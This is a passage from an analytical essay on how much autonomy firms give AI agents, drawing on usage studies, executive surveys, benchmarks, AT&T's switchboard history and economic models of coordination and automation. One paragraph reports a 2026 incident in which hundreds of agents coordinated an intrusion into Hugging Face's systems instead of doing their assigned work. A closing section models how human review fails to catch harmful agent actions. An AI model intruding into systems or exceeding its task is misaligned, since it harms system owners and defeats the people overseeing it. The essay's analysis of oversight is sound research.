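| Share of AI output that came from Codex and not ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
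| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions for a repeated workflow | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

On 11 June the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Johnston and colleagues argue that if a model's ability alone determined how it was used, people would use it in much the same way everywhere. They attribute the differences in use to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and whether a firm has a way to review the results. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits and know the technology unusually well, so some of the difference between OpenAI and other firms would remain even if every firm reorganised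 its work.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6 percent of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the tasks would take, and the sample was 0.1 percent of users. The Next Web points out that every statistic comes from OpenAI, which profits when people use Codex. The figures also cover only how long agents work and on what, not how closely people check the results.

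Anthropic's employees can't review everything their agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they build tools to monitor the agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of delays in sessions with these agents come from agents waiting for a person.

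Anthropic describes human attention as the bottleneck, but Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) notes that the company never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little. If staff let agents wait because the next task isn't worth doing, attention isn't what limits the agents' scope.

Both AI companies are unusual employers, but Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. These companies had made few layoffs but were hiring less, and their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Customers who agree to an interview are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. Still, their accounts fit the chaining model, in which a firm gains more by rearranging the steps of its work than by handing them to AI one at a time.

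### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys cover ordinary employers, but they record what executives say. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (December 2026) covers a poll of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, and mentions an IBM survey. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey of 140 respondents by the technology publication VentureBeat. Production changes are changes to the live system that customers use.

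| Survey | Evidence of wide scope | Evidence of caution |
|---|---|---|
| EY and Oxford Economics, reported in December | 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions; 21% let them start payments, and 19% sign and execute contracts | 55% name reliability or judgement among the top three barriers |
| IBM, reported in November | 48% say agents act across workflows | 75% say governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action |
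| VentureBeat, August | 56% of those with autonomous agents allow unreviewed production changes or plan to within a year | The share was 75% in July |

The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. An organisation counts towards EY's 41 percent if any of its agents may make or approve a material decision, even if that is a single agent approving refunds below some limit. VentureBeat asked only about production changes made without review. Its 56 percent combines the 32 percent of organisations with autonomous agents that already allow such changes, for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the 24 percent that are still building towards it. Anthropic's 0.8 percent is a share of actions, so it can be accurate even if a large minority of companies have an agent that can sign contracts.

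The fall from 75 to 56 percent in a month is hard to interpret. VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group of readers and panel members each time, and the August group contained more people with the final say on buying AI. Having more of them doesn't explain the fall, because their own share fell further, from 88 to 61 percent. Over the same month, the share of respondents who expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent. Only about 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents, however. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and Plumb acknowledges that the results may not hold for the wider market.

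EY sells advice on AI governance and IBM sells software for it, so both benefit from a finding that agents have powers their owners can't control. EY reports that only 6 percent of organisations can monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY's standard is strict, since a bank that constantly monitored its ten payment agents but ignored a hundred agents that take meeting notes would fail it. In the same survey, 99 percent reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year. EY didn't ask how serious the problems were, and because nearly every organisation reported one, the answers can't be used to tell careless firms from careful ones.

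In the survey, 54 percent of organisations that met EY's standard were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46 and 24 percent. Firms may give agents more scope once they can catch and undo mistakes, or firms that are keen on agents may both give them more scope and buy more controls. Either way, wide scope and close monitoring seem to go together, so a firm that strengthens its oversight isn't necessarily restricting its agents.

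### Why programmers delegate so much

The idea that interdependence keeps agents in narrow roles is hardest to reconcile with software. Agents have more scope in programming than in any other field with good data, even though a large program contains thousands of links between its parts. In an online shop, for example, the checkout, invoices and annual accounts may all use the same code to calculate sales tax, so a change that fixes the invoices can break the checkout.

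One reason is that programmers can test how the parts fit together. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A test suite checks the work as the second agent did at each step in the O-ring example, and it takes almost no effort to rerun. But if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding may affect both.

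Programmers can undo most mistakes because they keep every earlier version of the code, and an agent usually works on a separate copy that somebody merges into the main version later. An agent can also read nearly everything its task depends on, because most of it is in files. In Dessein and Santos's model, an agent in that situation should get all of the tasks, not just one.

Johnston and colleagues describe software work as digital, verifiable and full of modular subtasks. The modularity weakens the counterexample a little. Programmers design software so that its parts interact through a few fixed connections, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, so code may be less interdependent than a factory manager's decisions about staff, machines and layout. A change to one part can still break a checkout through the connections that remain.

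Digital access can't fully explain why agents are given more scope in programming than in other fields. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used a language model to label O\*NET tasks as digital or physical and found that 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital. Neither field has given agents nearly as much scope as programming has. But the label only means that people do the work on a computer, and a manager who negotiates by email still keeps much of what she knows to herself.

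Reversibility matters most when new code goes live. A change has the same dependencies before and after release, but afterwards a mistake reaches customers. Many employers who let agents write code freely still want a person to approve its release, as VentureBeat's 42 percent suggests. They have some reason to, since 61 percent of organisations that test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. Here employers seem to limit scope because of the harm a mistake could do rather than because of interdependence.

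### Research, where there may be no test to pass

AI research uses much of the same software, but a researcher also has to choose a question and decide whether an answer is interesting. OpenAI reports that AI use rose more in research than in any of its other departments. The median researcher's AI text output in June was 56 times its November 2025 level, though this does not measure the resulting findings.

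Some research agents work unsupervised for hours when they have a score to aim at. Nuro, a self-driving company that Anthropic features in its advertising for automatic approval, runs agents overnight that try to raise scores on its tests, and people review the code in the morning. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate how independently agents on the API acted, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those rated above 6 included agents that entered machine learning models in data science competitions, where a score usually decides the ranking.

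In both cases people had already chosen what to measure. Research as a whole is reciprocal, because each result can change the question, but a score fixed in advance excludes that part of the work. Both examples therefore fit the explanation from software that people delegate what they can test, and neither is evidence that anyone lets agents choose the questions.

### What benchmarks leave out

Employers can learn little from published tests about whether an agent can do a manager's or a lawyer's work. Wang and colleagues matched the examples in 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) to the occupations and skills in O\*NET. Most of the examples fall under computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of American workers.

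| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

A language model did the matching, and two people who checked 90 examples mostly agreed with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that researchers favour fields in which they can describe a task in a few sentences and check the answer automatically. Developers also train models on what they can score, so programming agents probably have better tools for checking their work and are more capable. The two advantages are hard to separate in the usage data.

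Wang and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the most complex tasks an agent performs well. This measures the agent's ability, not how much an employer lets it do.

Barres and colleagues ask how far benchmarks reproduce six conditions found inside organisations: activities depend on one another, different people hold the information, different people have the right to decide, timing matters, interests conflict, and circumstances change during the work. Few of the benchmarks they reviewed claim to include any of these conditions, and those that do don't necessarily measure them separately. Work with colleagues is almost absent from the benchmarks. Authority, when included, is usually a written policy for the agent to follow, and scattered information is usually in documents that the agent has to reconcile.

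In a typical benchmark, the agent has a clear objective, can look up everything relevant and has permission to act. Barres and colleagues point out that fixing these conditions is a sensible way to isolate technical skill. But it means that an employer can learn little from a high score about how an agent would handle the employee service-date problem, in which the sources disagree and some of them are people. A realistic test of that is difficult because it needs colleagues, and nobody has established that language models are good stand-ins for them. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers to help train and test models. Mercor would gain from demand for new kinds of benchmark, but that doesn't affect the authors' count of what existing benchmarks include.

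### Telling the explanations apart

Interdependence is only one possible reason for giving an agent a narrow role. The model may not be good enough, checking its work may cost too much, the law may hold a person responsible, users may not trust the agent yet, or the firm may fear that it will leak data or damage a system. All of these reasons would lead to much the same caution, so a survey that finds caution doesn't show which one is behind it. However, each would need a different change to address it.

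| Explanation | A comparison that would test it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The same workflow before and after the firm switches to a better model | Scope widens soon after the switch |
| Cost of checking | Projects that get automated tests and projects that don't, chosen at random | Scope widens where tests were added |
| Liability | The same task in places with and without a legal duty to sign | Scope is wider where nobody has to sign |
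| Trust | The same users, model and kind of task over several months | Scope widens with experience alone |
| Security | The same task on a live system and on an isolated copy | Scope is wider on the copy |
| Interdependence | The same task on its own and inside a longer job | Scope is narrower, or suddenly much wider, inside the job |

The last prediction has two parts because an employer may respond to costly hand-overs by giving the agent either less of the job or all of it.

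Each rival explanation has some evidence. In programming, long turns have grown smoothly, which counts against ability as the only limit, but the troubles of Andon Labs' shops suggest that ability matters a great deal elsewhere. Users approve agents' actions automatically more often as they gain experience, which fits trust, because the work presumably doesn't become less interdependent over that time. EY's comparison of firms with and without controls fits security. The software evidence best fits the explanation that autonomy depends on how hard the work is to check, although programming mistakes are also reversible and agents are more capable in that field.

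How long a task takes to check depends partly on interdependence, which makes it harder to compare their effects on autonomy. A lawyer takes a long time to check a brief partly because each argument relies on the facts, the research and what the client wants. Comparing only tasks that take equally long to check would therefore remove much of the effect of interdependence too. Researchers would need to measure both, but the usage studies by Anthropic and OpenAI don't measure how tasks depend on one another.

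Anthropic may already have the data for a good test of whether approval requests hold agents back. In mid-August it switched team plans to automatic approval but at first left the change optional for large companies, while the models and the work stayed the same. If turns became longer on team plans but not at the large companies, approval requests had been holding the agents back. If they didn't, the agents were stopping for some other reason, such as a missing password or a question that only a colleague could answer.

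## Whether interdependence is a lasting limit

The usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI cover about a year, which is too short to show whether interdependence delays automation by months or by decades. The American telephone network offers a much longer record. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine for connecting telephone calls. AT&T, which ran most of the network, did not replace its last local operators with such machines until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why it took so long.

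### How AT&T automated the switchboard

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, a task known as call switching. In a large city, the operator who answered the caller usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the destination. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half its workers were operators.

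Manual switching became harder as AT&T's telephone network grew, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers. An area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. AT&T's need for operators therefore grew faster than its network, and the company knew by the 1900s that manual switching had limits.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
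| 1889 | Strowger invents mechanical switching |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials produce no real savings or better service |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its subsidiaries to use machines in large cities, expecting to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators |
| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32 percent of AT&T's system uses dial |
| 1940 | 60 percent of the system uses dial |
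| 1978 | Santa Catalina Island, California, becomes the last place to change over |

Much of the difficulty lay outside the switchboard. AT&T had designed its telephones, numbers, directories, bills and prices for a system with operators. A customer in a large city asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a rotary dial couldn't send a name. AT&T solved this by assigning letters to the numbers on the dial, so customers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. It also had to rewire its exchanges, issue new handsets and directories, find other staff to handle information and emergency calls, and teach the public to dial through newspapers, radio and film previews. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, and Congress held hearings on the lost jobs.

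Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning a task that interacts with all of a firm's other activities. In their model, a firm has several activities, and each combines a task of its own with the integral task. The cost of activity $i$ is

$$g(i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0+\gamma_i) - \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\gamma_0=\gamma_i)$$

$\gamma_0$ is 1 if a machine does the integral task and 0 if a person does, and $\gamma_i$ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Each automated task saves $\alpha/2$. The firm saves a further $\beta$ if both tasks use the same technology, because billing works better with switching of the same kind, manual or automatic. The last column uses invented values, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

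| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1-\beta$ | 0.70 |
| The integral task only | $1-\alpha/2$ | 0.90 |
| Everything | $1-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.50 |

Automating only the integral task raises the cost from 0.70 to 0.90, so the firm would refuse the machine even if it were free. Feigenbaum and Gross prove that this holds whenever $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha/2$. Automating every task lowers the cost to 0.50, but the firm then has to pay for a machine for each one, which is worthwhile only if it sells enough. An employer who loses money by putting an agent in the middle of a human process has therefore learned little about what agents would save if they ran the whole process.

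### How much of the delay came from interdependence

Interdependence does not account for all 89 years. Until the late 1910s, the machines could not match operators on speed and accuracy, and manual service worked well. By the 1920s AT&T had a working system and had learned from experience a repeatable method for converting a town, but finishing took more than 50 more years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this later delay to market size. The machines' main benefit was avoiding the complexity of a large exchange, so small towns gained little from them.

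Interdependence therefore explains at most the first 30 years, and immature technology is also part of the explanation for that period. The two causes are hard to separate because AT&T spent part of its engineering effort making the machines fit the rest of the business.

Once a town was ready, the whole population began dialling on the same day in most small cities. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the first exchange converted. The remaining operators handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. They were older on average than operators had been before, which suggests that the remaining work needed more experience. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that people working as operators when their city converted were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying work or not working at all, although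 later generations of young women found other jobs.

Human oversight also continued. An earlier draft of the AT&T study, from March 2023, reports that the telephone companies employed more managers and service inspectors after automation, so each manager supervised fewer people. But they oversaw the system, and nobody handled individual local calls any more.

The telephone case is better evidence about delay than about authority. A call is connected either correctly or incorrectly, and the caller notices a mistake immediately. Connecting a call also doesn't require persuading anyone to accept a decision, as a head of engineering has to persuade her staff. Firms may adjust faster to AI agents, which can work through software the firms already have, while AT&T had to replace equipment in people's homes. But laws and customers' habits probably won't change any faster than they did then.

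### Three ways around interdependence

A firm can redesign its work into modules with few connections between them, as programmers do with software. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish point solutions, which fit into an existing process, from system solutions, which require a new one. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the three economists' example of fraud detection as a point solution, since a bank can score a payment for fraud without changing how it handles payments. "Ship-then-shop" retail, in which a shop sends customers goods it predicts they will want and takes back any they don't, is a system solution because it requires a new way of handling returns, stock and payment.

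Barcodes show how much a system solution can involve. Scanners replaced some of the work at the till, but shops got the full benefit only with inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packaging. The barcode then gave supplier and shop a fixed connection, much as the dialled number did for caller and exchange.

Dividing a task into modules also shifts work to other people. AT&T's machines could not process spoken requests, so customers took over part of the operator's job by looking up and dialling numbers themselves. A company that wants an agent to handle its purchasing might similarly require every department to fill in a structured request, which would leave the people writing the requests to resolve any ambiguity. Reciprocal work is the hardest to divide into modules.

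Firms can also record the context that people now carry in their heads. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to bring such knowledge to headquarters, and agents might also reduce how much unrecorded knowledge a firm depends on. When a person negotiates with a supplier, much of what she learns goes unrecorded. When an agent negotiates in writing, the firm can keep the whole exchange, including the options the agent rejected. As agents do more of the work, more context exists in a form that other agents can read. The record helps only if they can find and interpret the relevant part, and Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, often couldn't.

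Starting a new firm around agents avoids having to convert an old one. The first buyers of Strowger's machines were independent telephone companies, thousands of which entered the market after Bell's patents expired in 1894. A handful used the machines, mostly in small rural exchanges that had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock. AT&T's engineers studied those installations in 1904 and learned from them. A new firm escapes only internal dependencies, though, because it still has to deal with customers, suppliers and courts that expect to meet people.

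### Agents that can coordinate

Agents can take over a whole interdependent job only if they can work together. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that both AI's individual skills and coordination thresholds determine when the economy changes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of work people do. The paper behind the essay, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others.

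Imas and colleagues give an example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which penalises a weak area heavily. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a coder and a writer together average 5 on both skills and have a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would outperform every person in this economy working alone, but not the pair. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Copies of one AI model can't benefit from it, because they are all good and bad at the same things.

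Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the gains from dividing the work. If $y_*$ is the average coordination score of a firm's members, output per member is highest at a firm size of

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y_*}-1$$

The table applies this formula to several scores.

| Coordination $y_*$ | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the specialists in the example) | 6 |
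| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In Imas and colleagues' model, AI's competence doesn't affect a firm's best size. If AI got ten times better at coding and writing but no better at coordinating, each firm would produce far more, but its best size would stay the same. Once the model's measure of coordination passes 1, every added copy raises the output of all the others, and a single AI firm can take over a large market. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". Small markets can't absorb that much output, so some firms that employ people survive there.

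When AI in the example exceeds every human at both tasks but still coordinates imperfectly, the human coordinators who manage agents earn 0.48 and the specialists earn 0.39, because a coordinator makes a firm's capable AI copies more productive. When AI coordination passes the threshold, some of the coordinators lose their jobs and the specialists keep theirs. Human jobs that exist because agents coordinate badly are therefore at risk if agents get better at coordinating.

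Interdependence no longer protects human jobs in an all-AI firm. The firm's tasks may depend on one another as much as before, but agents do all of them. In the chain model, work returned to a person because some step needed one, whereas in an all-AI firm the first person to examine the work might be the customer.

Current agents coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they worked at cross-purposes, lost context when handing over work or failed to verify results. In another 2025 study, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. Newer models may do better, but Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. In training, teams of agents tend to settle into working separately.

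The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 are a partial exception. They exchanged 70,000 messages on their improvised board, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Imas and colleagues cite the incident as a breakdown of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned work and acted on false beliefs about how they were being scored. But it also shows that hundreds of agents can divide up a complicated task without being told to. Poor results on assigned teamwork may therefore understate what agents can do together.

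The model has gaps that matter for this question. It has no managers with legal authority, no liability and no trust between people, and it reduces everything that makes teamwork hard to a single score. Imas and colleagues stress that its scenarios are not forecasts. They also expect copies of an AI model to pursue a common objective, but the July incident gives some reason to doubt this, at least for the objective the developers intended.

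In a summary of the project, Imas concludes that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment or firm size. If so, several years of stable employment would not mean that interdependence was still a limit.

### Will all essential work be automated?

Imas and colleagues describe thresholds that AI might cross. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if it crosses all of them. He assumes that computers will be able to reproduce every kind of human work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit.

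Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the supply of bottleneck work grows too or its value rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. He proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while the economy produced more and more of everything else. Its value would rise until it was worth using computers to do it.

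In Restrepo's model, work becomes a bottleneck because the value of other work depends on it, so strong dependence between tasks is a reason to expect eventual automation rather than a lasting limit on it. However, the model leaves out the kind of dependence AT&T faced, where automating one task made another more expensive.

His examples divide the fields in which agents' roles are supposed to stay narrow, with decision-making, policing and national security as probable bottlenecks and judicial work, customer support and hospitality as possibly supplementary. Judges might therefore keep their jobs because the economy can grow without more judging, not because machines couldn't do it. Fortune quotes his view that much of today's work "may never be automated". People in such jobs would still earn a wage, but never more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share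 of national income would fall towards zero.

Garicano and his co-authors reject the assumption that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computing. Restrepo argues that enough computing would make up for the missing human touch in work that seems to need it, such as therapy. That may be right for therapy, which a patient can judge by whether it helps. But Garicano's claim is about authority, which depends on other people's recognition, and more computing doesn't confer that. If he is correct, authority is a bottleneck that machines can't take over, and the people who hold it become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Authority remains an exception only while institutions stay as they are and people use their authority instead of approving whatever an agent proposes.

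Garicano's arguments about trust and fairness also assume a firm with many people, whereas Imas and colleagues describe firms that may have almost none. Such a firm would still need a person or company to own it and sign its contracts, but one owner can do that for a very large firm.

### How fast would it happen?

Restrepo's result has no dates, so it is compatible with a transition that takes a century. The economist Tom Cunningham thinks such a slow transition is unlikely. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, he defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through robots. By that definition, an economy held back by a bottleneck only humans can clear doesn't have AGI yet. He therefore regards O-ring models, including Gans and Goldfarb's, as descriptions of the period before AGI.

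He also considers the objection that firms adopt new technology slowly, as AT&T did. Slow adoption would still change the economy quickly if the technology's potential grew fast enough. Suppose that every year AI doubles what the economy could produce, while actual production closes only 3.5 percent of the gap, a half-life of about 20 years. After five years, the economy could produce 32 times as much as at the start, and actual production would have almost tripled.

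The argument's weak point is the doubling, which assumes that AI workers can replace human workers throughout the economy from the start. If even one essential task still needed people, potential output would grow much more slowly. Cunningham acknowledges that he is describing what would follow from AGI, not predicting when it will arrive. His argument is a good reply to someone who expects ordinary growth after machines can do everything, but it has little bearing on agents that still make mistakes such as losing track of a café's bread orders.

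The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, draws on how technologies such as electricity spread to argue in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. New abilities, he argues, affect the economy only after people have built products around them and reorganised their work. AT&T's history fits this well. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically, with people doing work that complements AI.

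Narayanan and Cunningham disagree about whether ability or adoption sets the pace. Cunningham thinks that if AI is capable enough, the gains from adopting it will be large enough to overcome the obstacles. Narayanan thinks the obstacles would remain even after a breakthrough, unless it were a discontinuity such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect it to end human work suddenly.

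Narayanan also told an audience of AI researchers that they should set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI, and warned of a political backlash if they didn't. So people may keep their roles because they insist on it, whether or not interdependence makes them necessary. Whether they can insist depends partly on what their competitors do.

### When rivals drop the human check

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle claims and pays a person $4 to check each one. The agent gets 2 percent of claims wrong, the reviewer catches every mistake, and each mistake would otherwise cost $300 in all. Without the check, mistakes would cost an average of $6 per claim, so the check saves an average of $2 per claim.

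If insurers bear the whole cost of their mistakes, one that drops the check saves $4 per claim but loses $6. If half of that cost falls instead on customers who never notice they were underpaid, the insurer loses only $3 and comes out $1 ahead. It can then lower its prices, and a competitor that keeps the check has to find some other advantage, drop the check or lose business. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on checks that protect people outside the firm.

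AI can displace workers suddenly. In one of Imas and colleagues' simulations, AI has a competence of 4, against 5 for a well-matched team of people, and gradually gets better at coordinating. All twelve human specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper, the human-only firms disappear, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs, even though the AI is still worse at the tasks and its coordination score is well below 1. In another simulation, where AI and people work in the same firm, the number of specialists falls gradually to zero. A company that kept its staff would get less warning in the first case, because its own operations would look the same until customers left.

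Both simulations compare only costs, so they leave out any value customers place on knowing that a person was involved. Some customers would pay for human involvement, and a bank might advertise its human review as a reason to trust the bank. But customers can pay for real review only if they can tell whether a person reviewed the work or just signed it, which even courts have found difficult.

The telephone industry is a mixed precedent. Independent companies used automatic switching long before AT&T did, yet AT&T served nearly 80 percent of American telephones by 1932. It had bought many of the independents and refused to connect its customers with those outside its network, and a 1913 settlement with the government in effect made it a regulated monopoly. A company in that position can put off automating. Feigenbaum and Gross don't think the lack of competition explains AT&T's delay, because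 regulators let it justify higher prices by investing in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. The case still can't show how quickly a firm with aggressive rivals would have automated.

The surveys and usage studies of 2026 don't track whether cautious firms lose customers, so we can only judge roughly how strong this pressure is today. It is probably strongest in businesses such as online retail and software, where customers can switch easily and few laws require a person to be involved. Courts and welfare offices have no competitors, though budgets and backlogs can put similar pressure on them.

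A rule that applies to every firm removes the disadvantage of being careful. If all insurers had to check claims, they would all include the $4 cost in their prices, and none would lose business by paying it. Cunningham doubts that such rules would hold against very capable AI, because the reward for evading them, or for moving somewhere without them, would keep growing. In the insurer's case, evasion is worth $1 a claim, so if cheaper, faster agents let one company settle a hundred times as many claims, evasion would be worth a hundred times as much in total. The company could most easily evade the rule by keeping the reviewers and giving them less time.

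## What limited scope means for dangerous autonomous action

An insurer that keeps its reviewers but gives them less time hasn't changed its agents' formal scope, yet its agents can now do more harm. To estimate how much more, it helps to split exposure to dangerous action into five factors. Over a month or a year, expected harm is roughly

$$H = N \times u \times p \times (1-r) \times S$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the agents take, $u$ is the share that no person effectively checks, and $p$ is the chance that an action is harmful. The variable $r$ is the chance that somebody reverses a harmful action before it does damage, and $S$ is the average damage when nobody does.

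A check lowers $u$ only if the reviewer would catch the problem. If people review a share $c$ of the actions and miss a fraction $m$ of the harmful ones they review, then $u = 1 - c(1-m)$. When Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into a coding study, the testers refused only 13.6 percent of them, so $m$ was 0.864. If a company's staff reviewed 80 percent of actions and missed harmful ones at the same rate, $u$ would be 89 percent, although its managers would probably estimate it at 20 percent.

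The formula also multiplies averages, which works only if the factors are unrelated. A company could check 95 percent of its agents' actions but leave every payment unchecked. Its average $u$ would look good, but the product would badly understate the harm.

| Factor | Effect of interdependence | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions, $N$ | Falls if people keep the connected tasks, rises if an agent gets the whole cluster | The price of running agents |
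| Share unchecked, $u$ | Falls if the firm checks every hand-over, rises if it chains the steps | Staff time, law, liability |
| Chance of harm, $p$ | Rises, because the agent often lacks context that other people hold | The model's ability and behaviour |
| Chance of reversal, $r$ | Falls, because later work builds on the mistake | Backups and delays |
| Severity, $S$ | Rises, because a mistake spreads to connected tasks | Permissions |

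The claim that interdependence reduces expected harm from agents depends on $N$ and $u$ falling, but interdependence also raises the other three factors. Suppose it leads a firm to halve both $N$ and $u$, which alone would cut expected harm to a quarter. If it also raises $p$ by half, raises the share of mistakes that nobody reverses from 50 to 75 percent, and doubles the average harm those mistakes cause, expected harm is about 12 percent higher than before. Expected harm would fall if the firm cut delegation more sharply, so whether interdependence raises or lowers it overall is an empirical question.

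### The same twelve steps, arranged three ways

Suppose a wholesaler handles 1,000 customer returns a month, and each takes twelve steps, from reading the customer's message to paying the refund. AI does every step, taking one action per step, so it takes 12,000 actions a month. One in 1,000 of these actions is harmful, such as paying the wrong account. All the numbers are invented.

The wholesaler has three options. It can give the whole job to one agent, which works through the twelve steps in a draft copy of the records. An employee reviews the finished return before anything takes effect and catches half of the harmful actions. It can instead give each step to a separate agent and have the employee check every output before it goes further, and she then catches nine in ten. Or it can use twelve agents with no checks and let each work directly in the live system, with permission to change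 any customer's record and pay out money.

| | One agent, twelve-step chain | Twelve checked agents | Twelve unchecked agents with wide permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a month | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Share that nobody catches | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of those that nobody reverses | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of each | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm a month | $6,000 | $1,200 | $180,000 |

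The twelve unchecked agents have the narrowest possible tasks but cause thirty times as much expected harm as the agent with the broadest task. Permissions account for most of that gap. If the unchecked agents could change only the draft copy, their expected harm would be $12,000, twice that of the chain. The size of the gap depends on the invented figures, but dividing a job into twelve roles does not by itself change any of the five factors.

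The checked agents come closest to the narrow, supervised roles that the argument predicts, and they are the safest. But checking them takes employees 400 hours a month at two minutes a check, compared with 33 hours for the chain. The extra 367 hours prevent $4,800 of harm, or about $13 for each extra hour, so a firm that pays its staff more than that will prefer the chain.

The average cost can also hide a rare but very large loss. An average of $20,000 could come entirely from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $200 million. With nine unreversed harmful actions a month, the wholesaler would go about 93 years, on average, before such a loss, so it would see no warning in its own records. A thousand similar firms would together suffer about eleven such losses a year.

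### Why limited scope might be enough

The strongest argument that limited scope makes agents safer is that a large harm requires several things one agent may not have. To steal a great deal of money from a company, an agent would need access to the accounts, authority to pay, and enough time before anyone checked. Banks have long divided access and authority between people, so that whoever enters a payment can't also approve it. Interdependent work often separates them without anyone planning it. It also provides checks without a manager scheduling them, because the next person notices when her own work doesn't fit, as the clerk does when her totals disagree with a department's records.

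Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought AI would more likely develop as a large collection of services than as the single superintelligent agent with its own goals that many writers on AI risk expected. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded time and resources, then deliver a result. Someone who wanted a bridge could ask several services for competing designs, ask others to criticise them, and then choose. Together the services could do almost anything, because some would develop new ones, but no individual service would need long-term aims.

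Companies have since built many long-running agents, which were unnecessary but still possible in Drexler's account. The chain model suggests they did so because a firm saves a person's time whenever it lets an agent continue to the next step. Bounded services are therefore safer but cost more to use, and firms will choose them only where someone values the safety.

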